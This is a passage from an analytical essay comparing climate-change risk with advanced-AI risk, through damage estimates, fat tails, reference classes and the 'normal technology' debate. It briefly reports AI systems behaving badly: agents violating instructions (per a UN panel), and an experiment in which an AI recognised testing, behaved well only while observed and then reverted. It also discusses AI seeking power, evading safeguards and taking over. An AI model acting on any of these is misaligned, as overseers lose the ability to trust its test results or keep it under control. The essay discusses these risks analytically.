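| 4°C | 3.8% | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 8.5% | 12.5% | 50% |

The first degree or two of warming can't show which column is right. Weitzman chose his 50% figure as a plausible illustration, much as Nordhaus chose a simple square.

Other economists have used past weather to estimate the damage from climate change, and many of their results are higher than Nordhaus's. Much depends on whether a hot year lowers output only for that year or slows growth for good. If warming reduced growth from 2% to 1.8% a year, the change would be hard to see in any one year, but incomes in 2100 would be nearly 14% lower. Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel, who allowed for lasting effects, estimated in 2015 that very high emissions would make world income in 2100 23% lower than it would be without climate change. In a 2024 working paper, Adrien Bilal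 and Diego Känzig compared years of unusually high global temperature with later output and estimated a loss of 12% for each degree of warming.

Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) have retracted the most prominent high estimate. They reported in *Nature* in April 2024 that climate change would lower world income by 19% within 26 years, at a cost of $38 trillion a year by 2049. Central banks used the work widely, according to Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025). *Nature* published the retraction on 3 December 2025, and PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) states that the changes to the study were too large for a correction.

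Retraction Watch (2025) describes two problems with the study. It projected a 62% loss of world GDP by 2100, about three times as large as similar earlier estimates, and critics found that anomalous data from Uzbekistan explained much of the excess. Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and PIK, also argued that the study had treated regions with similar economies as independent evidence, and that its results were not statistically significant once this was corrected. The three scientists accepted most of the criticism and revised their 26-year estimate from 19% to 17%, with more uncertainty. Schötz was still not satisfied, and the new version had not passed peer review when they retracted the old one.

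The retraction removes one reason to expect very large losses, but it does not show that the losses will be small. The original 19% loss was relative to a future without further climate change. A loss of that size would be a serious harm, but if incomes would otherwise grow by 2% a year, people would still be about 36% richer after 26 years.

### When the worst outcomes dominate

Weitzman raised a more fundamental objection to estimates of average damage in a 2009 paper, arguing that a small chance of ruin could outweigh everything else in the calculation. This can happen when a distribution is fat-tailed, meaning that extreme values remain likely enough to matter. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as that of human height, extreme values become rare so quickly that they barely affect the average. Weitzman thought scientists had too little evidence to rule out extreme warming, and he very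 roughly estimated a 5% chance of eventually exceeding 10°C and a 1% chance of exceeding 20°C.

The effect depends on γ, the curvature of utility. If γ is 2, halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them. Suppose each further halving is a third as likely as the one before. Each halving then adds 4 × 1/3 times as much to the expected value of an extra dollar as the one before. The contributions keep growing, so their sum is infinite, and society should sacrifice almost everything to have a little more in the worst futures. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. If each halving were a tenth as likely as the one before, the contributions would shrink and the sum would be finite.

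Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The same reasoning would call for unlimited spending against asteroids and any other threat with a fat tail, yet people accept small risks of death every day for modest rewards. When Nordhaus ran DICE with extreme assumptions, he found that a catastrophe required high climate sensitivity, sharply rising damage and policy failure all at once. He expected governments to learn and change their policies before a catastrophe happened.

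Weitzman accepted that the true answer was not infinite, but even with a limit on losses, the answer depends heavily on where that limit lies, which no data can identify. In the example above, if consumption can fall no lower than 1/32 of today's level, the sum is about 14 times the contribution from a future with no loss. If it can fall to 1/1,024, the sum is about 68 times as large. Nordhaus was right that an infinite answer cannot guide policy, but he did not remove this sensitivity to the worst cases. Weitzman also doubted that governments could change course quickly enough, since CO2 stays in the air for centuries.

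Newer evidence has lowered the estimated chance of extreme warming. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, there seemed to be about a 1 in 6 chance that doubling CO2 would warm the world by more than 4.5°C. Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* explains that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) now considers it 95% likely that the warming would be below 5°C.

### Is climate change an existential risk?

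Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Climate Endgame* that scientists have neglected the worst outcomes of climate change, and called for a research programme on whether it could cause worldwide collapse or human extinction. They gave four reasons for concern. Changes in climate contributed to the fall of earlier societies and to all five great mass extinctions. Warming could set off other disasters, such as wars. It could strain food, finance and government until they failed together. It could also stop survivors from recovering after a nuclear war or another catastrophe.

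The evidence on food is especially worrying. The chance that the four largest maize-growing regions all lose more than a tenth of their production in the same year rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. In some simulations, layers of low cloud also break up and add about 8°C of warming, but at roughly 1,200 parts per million of CO2, nearly three times today's level.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that such risks deserve study but denied that scientists neglect them. About half of the scenario references in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts were to two very-high-emissions scenarios that many researchers now consider implausible. *Climate Endgame* also used a scenario with heavy coal use and no climate policy to project that two billion people would live in extreme heat by 2070. Under a more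 plausible high-emissions scenario, Burgess and colleagues expected 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming and a loss of 2% to 15% of world GDP by 2100. They still expected income per person to more than double in most countries.

In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues, who also wrote *Climate Endgame*, answered that moderate emissions could still cause high warming if the Earth reacted more strongly than expected. They also thought relying on models like DICE was poor risk management and, like Weitzman, compared climate policy to insurance. They divided the danger into five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, direct impacts, the fragility of societies and people's reactions. They calculated that even if each layer had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would be about 5%.

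That calculation assumes that a failure in any one layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. But high emissions kill people only if they lead to warming and the warming causes harm. If a catastrophe required failures in at least two of the five layers, the chance would be only about 0.1%. Kemp and colleagues point out that the layers are not independent, which could raise that chance, but the 99% figure was only an illustration.

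The two groups also disagreed over the effects of talking about catastrophe. Burgess and colleagues pointed out that fears of overpopulation had helped justify forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy. Kemp and colleagues replied that research on nuclear winter had strengthened campaigns for disarmament. Both examples are fair, but neither helps establish how likely a climate catastrophe is.

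Much of the dispute concerns disasters that would not be existential. *Climate Endgame* defines global catastrophic risk as the chance of losing a quarter of the world's people along with severe disruption to systems such as food supply. Such a loss would still leave about six billion people alive. Even severe warming would probably leave some cooler regions fit for farming, so extinction would most likely also require another danger, such as a war that warming helped start.

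Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change over the next century at about 1 in 1,000, the same as for nuclear war, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). The figure is his judgement rather than the output of a model. *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), a report that accompanies the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, gives some of the odds behind such judgements. The chance of 6°C of warming under current policies once seemed to be above 10%, but the report puts it well below 1%. It puts the chance of 4°C at around 5%.

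In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord concludes that the existential risk from climate change has fallen since he made his estimate, for two reasons. First, emissions are on a lower path than many people feared, partly because governments and companies acted, and this reduced the danger itself. Second, scientists have narrowed the range for climate sensitivity and found that extreme warming was always less likely than they had thought. Only the fall in emissions is evidence that societies can reduce a danger that growth has created.

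## Is climate change a good analogy for advanced AI?

Climate change is a danger that growth created and that humanity will probably survive, so both optimists and pessimists about AI compare the two.

### Serious but survivable

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the software engineer Barak Gila argues that AI risk is like climate change, "real, but not existential". He expects autonomous AI agents within a few years, doubts that anyone will be able to control their goals precisely, and thinks companies and armies will use them heavily anyway. But he believes ordinary precautions can contain the danger. Developers would keep a model from acting on the internet while they tested it, and people would approve its important decisions. If an AI system took control of something and began to do harm, soldiers would destroy whatever it controlled.

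The climate half of the comparison, that warming is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, has good support. Ord estimates the chance at about 1 in 1,000 over a century. In an October 2025 memo, Bill Gates wrote that warming "will not lead to humanity's demise" (E&E News, *Bill Gates soft-pedals on climate in new memo*). The memo angered many climate scientists, but E&E News' *Scientists fume over Bill Gates climate memo* describes a fear that it sent the wrong message just before UN negotiations.

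However, humanity will probably survive warming for reasons that don't apply to AI. The damage from warming builds up over decades, which gives people time to adapt, and some cooler regions would remain fit for farming. Gila's conclusion therefore depends entirely on his precautions, and the evidence on those is discouraging. A UN panel of 40 experts found in July 2026 that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that AI agents have already violated instructions, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*.

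Gila also advises anyone who puts the chance of AI killing everyone by 2035 below 5% to stop worrying until 2030, because some likelihoods "round to zero". But 5% is 50 times Ord's estimate for climate change over a century.

### Products that endanger everyone

Pessimists use climate change to show that a profitable technology can endanger everyone while incomes rise. Ozone depletion is another example. Around 1930, Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to replace the toxic and flammable gases then used in refrigerators. CFCs made kitchens safer and sold well. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that sunlight would break CFCs apart high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. For more than 40 years, anyone who judged CFCs by income or health would have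 seen only benefits.

Scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported in 1985 that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. Existing models had predicted a slow, worldwide thinning. They missed the Antarctic hole because they left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles.

The world also had some luck. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that manufacturers could have used bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine is about 100 times as destructive to ozone, atom for atom, and he thought its use would have caused severe ozone losses worldwide in the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

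Fossil fuels and CFCs refute the claim that a technology must be safe if it makes people richer, but they don't show how often such dangers arise. Companies have sold a vast number of profitable products, and very few have threatened the whole world. Neither fossil fuels nor CFCs came close to causing extinction.

### People who raise alarms

Some optimists say that warnings about climate and AI come from the same kind of person. In his 2023 manifesto, Andreessen listed "existential risk" alongside "sustainability" and "the limits of growth" as names for a single campaign against technology. In *Thinking About AI*, the investor Albert Wenger instead compares how people react to the warnings. He thinks many dismiss the idea that AI could wipe out humanity because it seems absurd and its believers seem strange, much as they dismiss the more extreme views about climate.

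David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, has made a similar accusation about AI alone. He blamed public distrust on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by a few rich donors, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Sacks cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion to those donors, and a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

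Many of the donors belong to the effective altruism movement. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than extinction. If so, campaigns about extinction probably explain little of the difference between the countries. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, told Roytburg that it believes technology has drastically improved human well-being, which is evidence against the idea that it opposes technology in general.

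The history of climate science shows that the source of a claim is a poor guide to its truth. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues found in 2023 that Exxon's own scientists had projected global warming accurately for decades, while the company publicly cast doubt on such projections. People who raised alarms also had very different records. Ehrlich's worst forecasts failed, but Zeke Hausfather and colleagues found that 10 of 17 warming projections from 1970 onwards matched later temperatures. That rose to 14 after they adjusted for differences between expected and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

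*Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that people should trust a doctor over a child to read a scan, but perhaps not to predict an apocalypse, because forecasts that look more than a decade ahead and depend on several assumptions may be about things nobody can know. The climate projections looked further ahead than that and still did well, so expertise can be useful over long horizons. But those projections relied on well-tested physics, and AI researchers have nothing comparable for predicting what future systems will do.

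Some AI scientists also object to apocalyptic language. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had recently left the AI company Anthropic, said that developers believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Asked about such statements, Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive and member of the UN panel, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. More usefully, the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, which experts still disagree about.

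### Present and future harm

In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in the *Washington Post* that people should fear what AI is doing now, including its effects on jobs and its use in surveillance, and stop worrying about evil superintelligence. The writer Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* by imagining someone who argues that because climate change already contributes to hurricanes and wildfires, nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100. Alexander's reply succeeds because present harm is no evidence against greater harm later, but it gives no reason to think the later harm is likely.

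Eugene Norman, one of Alexander's readers, objected that future climate change is a continuation of today's, whereas narrow AI, which performs a single kind of task, may never lead to superintelligence. Alexander answered in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* that the algorithms that learn these tasks are less narrow than the tasks. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, mastered Go, chess and shogi. He expected learning systems to become steadily more general, though he thought acting on goals might require breakthroughs.

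Much of that change has since happened. AI now shows expert-level reasoning in mathematics and science, and the UN panel expects a shift towards agents that carry out real-world tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. Norman's objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2021. But AI still differs from climate change because nobody can estimate how much danger a doubling of its abilities would add, whereas physicists can estimate the warming from a doubling of CO2.

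Acemoglu's position also raises the question of whether concern about distant disasters draws attention away from present ones. Gates complained that climate campaigners had neglected better ways of helping people. In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, Alexander argues that two concerns can compete or support each other. For example, people who worry about police brutality probably worry more about police fabricating evidence too. He thinks concerns about present and future AI risks can also support each other, since methods for understanding how an algorithm makes parole decisions might help researchers discover a more powerful system's hidden goals.

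### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen argues that research on AI risk lacks the formal models that climate research has. In 2023 he asked for the leading refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk from advanced AI is high, a request that *Where's the foom?* quotes. He repeated the challenge that May on the podcast EconTalk. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes him as saying that anyone can examine the assumptions of models of COVID-19 or climate change, and that researchers test those models against data, but that 20 years of serious discussion of existential risk from AI had not produced a single model. He did not want to dismiss the idea, but he wanted its supporters to publish models instead of long online essays that add argument upon argument and make readers anxious.

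Cowen has held a climate optimist to the same standard, telling him to publish his case with models and see whether it survived peer review. The demand is reasonable because a model shows which assumptions a conclusion depends on and lets critics change them.

Readers offered Cowen three papers. One was *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, in which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divides the danger into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

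| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its own situation | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making such AI safe is much harder than making unsafe AI that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
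| The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. A critic can see exactly where to disagree, but the probabilities are Carlsmith's own judgements, and small disagreements about several of them can add up to a large difference in the result. If the third, fourth and fifth probabilities were 15%, 30% and 10%, the result would be 0.2%. If they were 70%, 80% and 70%, it would be 19%.

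Others pointed to the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which connects similar questions in a diagram. Separate models can supply some of the probabilities, such as how likely advanced AI is to arrive by a given year. One defender argued that this was as much as anyone could fairly ask. Governments use war games and expert judgement to assess the chance of a war over Taiwan, because no equation can predict what leaders will decide. Another reader doubted Cowen would be satisfied, since economists distinguish a model from a set of expert opinions. Cowen might want a model of how AI companies, regulators and AI systems would respond to their incentives.

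Economists such as Jones have since published models of AI and extinction, but they assume a level of risk rather than deriving it. Climate economists also have to guess how much damage extreme warming would do, but they can use physics to estimate how much warming to expect from a given amount of CO2.

A participant in the discussion of Cowen's challenge argued that some real dangers cannot be modelled in advance. Ten million years ago, nobody could have built a data-tested model showing that the descendants of chimpanzees would threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The animals lived on different continents, and a sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee. The example shows that a danger can be real without a model, but the participant chose it knowing the outcome, and most pairs of species on different continents never threatened each other.

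Another participant offered $300 for a model of the narrower question of how quickly AI could improve itself. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines produce materials for more machines, so their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, a program that turns code into software, can also improve itself, but the gains soon run out. The participant wanted to know which pattern AI would follow, and said that a model would need more work if it implied a takeover in 1982. Cowen asked for a similar check against the past.

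Cowen claimed vindication in *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025) after the critic titotal examined the model behind AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario for the rapid arrival of superhuman AI. The model gave about a 40% probability to a curve on which AI's abilities double faster and faster. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings occur within 45 months, however weak the AI is at the start. titotal found that a simple three-parameter curve fitted past data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

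The errors support Cowen's view that such forecasts need careful scrutiny, but they are weaker evidence for peer review in particular. The AI Futures Project published its model, and titotal criticised it within three months. *Nature*'s reviewers approved the Potsdam study of climate damage, but its authors retracted it 20 months later. The AI 2027 model was also about when powerful AI would arrive, so even a perfect version could not have shown whether humanity would survive it.

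### What follows from uncertainty

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) wrote that nobody at the start of printing or the fossil-fuel era knew what changes would follow. He argued that the right attitude to AI is therefore "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, and concluded that society should "take the plunge".

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander describes the "safe uncertainty fallacy" as moving from "nobody knows what will happen" to "it will be fine". His example is a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but that would hardly be reassuring.

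Alexander considers three ways to defend Cowen. The first is that inventions have never wiped out humanity, so the base rate is low. Alexander replies that the choice of base rate is disputed, since more intelligent human species replaced less intelligent ones several times. The second is that extinction is only one of perhaps 100 possible outcomes. But those outcomes need not be equally likely, and anyone could lower the estimated risk by listing more harmless ones. The third is that people should assume a danger is absent until someone proves it exists. In response, Alexander recalls that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some experts treated a lack of studies on human-to-human transmission as reassuring.

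These replies succeed, but Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is also weak. He says a person who knows nothing about a claim should give it a 50% chance, which would mean a 50% chance that AI causes extinction. But if the possible outcomes are extinction, permanent loss of control without extinction, and neither, treating them as equally likely gives extinction only a one-third chance. Alexander puts the risk at 33%, but he bases that on having thought about AI at length, not on this rule.

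Cowen's fossil-fuel example also supports his argument less than it seems to. Nobody foresaw global warming when people first burned coal in large quantities, but Arrhenius could predict it in 1896 because he understood the mechanism.

Cowen has a better case than the one Alexander attacks. He argues that the relative stability of recent decades is ending anyway, so continuing as before is not an option. He thinks AI could help with other existential risks and that a pause might let China take the lead. He also supports research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and has funded some of it. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) summarizes his view that people worried about AI are too willing to limit freedom and strengthen the state to reduce an uncertain risk.

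On this reading, Cowen wants governments to have checkable evidence before they restrict people. That is a fair rule for policy, but it does not justify confidence in going ahead. Nobody has published a model showing that advanced AI will be safe, and Cowen's claims about China and the failure of international cooperation are forecasts too. He also accepts some forecasts about AI. The Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now* notes that in 2026 he joined hundreds of others in signing a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.

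### A panel like the IPCC

In 2023, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman (then head of Inflection AI) and Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) each proposed an AI version of the IPCC, the body that assesses climate research for governments. That November, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chaired the first full edition, which 96 experts produced in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. Like the IPCC, the report summarises evidence without recommending particular policies.

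Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, a separate body. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* says that its members serve three-year terms and are independent of governments and companies. IPCC scientists write their own reports, but governments approve the summaries line by line. This is slow, but it makes the findings harder for governments to disown.

Both AI bodies have less evidence to work with than the IPCC. Climate scientists can share temperature records and compare dozens of models. The UN panel found that existing tools for AI safety often depend on limited test data that companies choose to disclose. AI also changes much faster. The IPCC publishes major assessments every five to eight years, while the panel reports that the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. Even with annual reports, that complexity would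 grow three- to eightfold between reports.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Governments have acted on incomplete evidence before. They signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had confirmed that chlorine from CFCs was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. They signed the UN climate convention in 1992, although the IPCC had said in 1990 that scientists were unlikely to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for at least a decade. In both cases, however, researchers had already published a mechanism that others could test.

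### What survives the differences

Nuclear weapons and ozone depletion are two further precedents for a danger that technology creates.

| | Climate change | Ozone depletion | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Decades to centuries | Years to decades | Minutes to hours once a war begins | Abilities grow within months; speed of a catastrophe unknown |
| Physical understanding | Strong for warming, weaker for damage | Strong, though models missed the Antarctic hole | Strong for explosions, weak for decisions to launch | Weak for how future systems will behave |
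| Measurable warning signs | CO2 and temperature | Ozone levels | Crises and false alarms | Test results and incidents, of uncertain meaning |
| Reversibility | Warming lasts for centuries | Ozone recovers over decades | Countries can cut arsenals but cannot undo a war | People can shut down today's systems but perhaps not a successful takeover |
| Incentives | Most benefits of restraint go to others | Few producers and good substitutes | Rivalry, limited by fear of retaliation | Few leading developers, large profits and rivalry |
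| Does the hazard itself pursue goals? | No | No | No, though its owners do | Possibly |

These differences don't affect the point that rising incomes don't prove safety, or Alexander's point that present harm does not rule out worse harm later. But the hope that AI will be serious but survivable, like climate change, depends on the two being alike in most rows of the table. AI dangers would have to develop slowly, give clear warnings and leave people time to correct their mistakes.

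The response to ozone depletion offers some hope that governments can restrain a profitable technology. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, resisted limits for years but supported an international agreement from 1986. Advanced AI also has only a few leading developers. However, refrigerators work well with other coolants, whereas a company that gives up advanced AI has no obvious substitute.

The incentives for advanced AI are closer to those for nuclear weapons than to those for climate change. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner expects advanced AI to be the most powerful weapon ever made. He rejects both shutting AI down and just going ahead, and proposes a crash programme of alignment research modelled on Operation Warp Speed, which sped up COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. Comparing AI to a weapon works well for rivalry between countries, but the comparison assumes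 that people remain in control of the AI.

Alexander argues that superintelligent AI would be "an entirely new class of actor", over whose ethics people would have only partial control. Unlike CO2, an AI system that pursued its own goals might look for ways around safeguards and hide the warning signs. Alexander describes a laboratory experiment in which an AI system learned to recognise when researchers were testing it, behaved well during the tests and went back to its faulty behaviour afterwards. The experiment involved a simple system and does not show that advanced AI would deceive people. But researchers cannot assume that the results of an AI safety test are unaffected by observation, as they can with a thermometer reading.

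## Does the good record of earlier technologies extend to advanced AI?

The track-record argument draws on many inventions, whereas comparing advanced AI with climate change or nuclear weapons relies on one precedent at a time. The argument still requires choosing which inventions to include, and the base rate for AI depends heavily on that choice. Statisticians call this the reference class problem.

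### Four classes, four base rates

Someone who knew only what class of technology advanced AI belongs to could use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate its chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If none of 24 earlier cases in that class had caused one, the rule would give 1/26, or about 4%.

| Class that includes AI | Past cases | Catastrophes | Estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer inventions, such as the radio and the refrigerator | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
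| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity | 24 | 0 | 4% |
| Weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological and chemical) | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Arrivals of a more capable human species | 3 | 3 | 80% |

The figure of 1,000 consumer inventions is a round number. The 24 general-purpose technologies come from a list by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, which runs from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. In the last row, the newcomers were modern humans, and a catastrophe means the extinction of the species they met: the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and the small *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia.

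None of these percentages is a usable estimate. The first three classes contain no existential catastrophe, so the estimate rises from 0.1% to 20% only because the classes get smaller. Nobody would have survived to record such a catastrophe if it had happened. In the last class, the older species did die out, but a changing climate may have helped to kill them off, and they did not design the newcomers as people design AI.

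A person can also give some weight to several classes. *AI is Both*, an essay on managing AI risk, argues that AI is a technology and may also be a new species that threatens human survival. Giving the consumer class a weight of 95% and the species class 5% would produce an overall estimate of about 4%, nearly all of it from the species class. Getting below 1% would require cutting the species weight to about 1%. A person can therefore find the comparison with ordinary inventions more convincing and still not reach a very low estimate.

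### Past panics

Andreessen treats AI as an ordinary invention. In a 2023 essay for his investment firm, a16z, he wrote that every important new technology, from electric lighting and cars to radio and the internet, had set off a moral panic. He accepted that many of these technologies did harm, and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. But he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", arguing that AI has no more goals than a toaster and is code that people build, own and control.

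His list of panics is good evidence that public fear is a poor guide to danger. It provides less evidence about extinction, because few people feared that radio or electric lighting would kill everyone. His point about goals is weaker. A heat-seeking missile isn't alive and has no desires, but it still follows its target. The danger from an AI system likewise depends on what it does, whether or not it has desires.

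Andreessen also overstates the record. He claims that intelligence has raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. Average world income was about $14,700 in 2016, so a 10,000-fold rise would mean people once lived on less than $1.50 a year. His figure is closer to the growth of the whole world economy, much of which came from population growth.

LeCun, who has also cited the failed alarms about writing and printing, has compared AI with jet engines. Engineers made jets extremely reliable by improving them for decades, without first producing a general theory of jet safety. This is a reasonable reply to people who demand proof of safety in advance. But engineers learned much of what they know by investigating crashes, and nobody could investigate an AI disaster that killed everyone.

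People can group AI with earlier inventions and still support regulating it. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* compares AI with major advances since the printing press, and proposes that independent experts monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case that AI will resemble earlier technologies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI could change the world as much as electricity did, though the change would take decades. They also think people can remain in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

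*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) describes four stages between a new AI ability and its effects on society. Developers improve a model, companies build products with it, users learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage takes time. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day.

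Speeding up one stage does little to speed up the others. If scientists need two years to discover a drug and eight to test it, AI that makes discovery ten times as fast cuts the total only from 10 years to 8.2. For similar reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI systems could repeatedly improve their own design until they reach superintelligence, meaning they far surpass humans in nearly every field. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves such self-improvement.

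Slow adoption is good evidence about jobs and incomes but much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor make this distinction themselves in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They note that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse relies instead on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

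Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the internet. When malicious programs began to spread between computers, companies improved browsers and operating systems, fixed flaws faster and paid people to report them. Governments did not have to restrict access to computers. For years, automated tools have been better than people at finding many software flaws, and they are now used mainly for defense even though anyone can download them. But Narayanan and Kapoor also recall a brief period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites.

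The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's economic effects have looked normal so far, but he thinks its risks are abnormal. New abilities can surprise even the developers, which he believes could justify stopping companies from selling dangerous systems. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that governments could enforce limits on nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, whereas AI has no such bottleneck and rivals can match the leading models within months.

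This is a good argument for building defences early, but it also makes AI look more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect. Bostrom's imaginary homemade bomb is frightening because anyone could get the materials. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker with a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances. Such measures could stop many attackers but would be less effective against an attack that needed only software.

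*AI as Normal Technology* bases its optimism partly on what governments do. It describes its view as a prescription as well as a prediction, and calls government investment in resilience underwhelming. In earlier slides with the same title, Narayanan wrote that preparation for catastrophic risks still needed work but was on track. The record of past inventions can't establish that governments will make the necessary investments.

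Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to know that the probability of extinction is low. According to a summary of their essay, Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that estimates of AI risk lack the kind of data insurers use to calculate risk. That criticism applies to confident estimates of 0.1% as well as to estimates of 50%. As Manheim argues, even a normal technology can hurt most of the people who live through its arrival.

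### Technologies that repair their own damage

The economic historian Joel Mokyr offers a reason to expect the good record to continue. He argues that new technologies often "bite back" by causing unexpected problems, and that people then invent solutions, which may cause new problems.

Leaded petrol fits this pattern. From the 1920s, oil companies added lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking, and the exhaust damaged the brains of children who breathed it. Refiners later found other ways to prevent knocking. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

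Some countries took decades to adopt the remedy for leaded petrol, and humanity had that time because leaded petrol was never going to kill everyone. Mokyr's argument gives good grounds for optimism about dangers that leave people time to find a solution. The main dispute is whether advanced AI would leave them that time.

### Barnett's case against an exception for AI

People who want to pause AI development often say they support technology and economic growth in general, with AI as the one exception. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, thinks this position will become harder to defend. In simple growth models, AI that could replace human labour would raise the growth rate tenfold or more. AI would then drive almost all improvement in living standards, so stopping it would mean stopping growth. He compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity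 in 1880.

If Barnett is right, a pause would be very expensive. After ten years, an economy that grew by 20% a year would be about five times as large as one that grew by 2%. But a pause would only delay that growth, and it could be selective. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes to block uncontrollable general-purpose AI and superintelligence while companies build many other kinds of AI.

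One of Barnett's readers expected growth above 5% a year even if AI stopped improving in 2027, because companies would still be adapting it to uses such as robotics. Barnett was sceptical, pointing out that limits on AI chips would slow robotics too, since developers train robots partly in computer simulations. They disagree about how much growth would be lost by being cautious, which doesn't affect the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe.

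Barnett also denies that AI's risks are unique. He argues that major technologies have always destroyed the world as people at the time knew it. The spread of farming brought wars, slavery and displacement that wiped out hunter-gatherer cultures, but humanity continued. He expects people and AI systems to live together peacefully. Even if AI replaced humans, he thinks the world would go on, because AI systems would be part of it.

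This precedent is hardly reassuring about human survival, because those hunter-gatherer cultures disappeared. It is reassuring only to someone who thinks a future without humans could be good. Such a future would presumably have to contain AI systems whose lives had value of their own, and nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AI system has experiences.

### The case for a break

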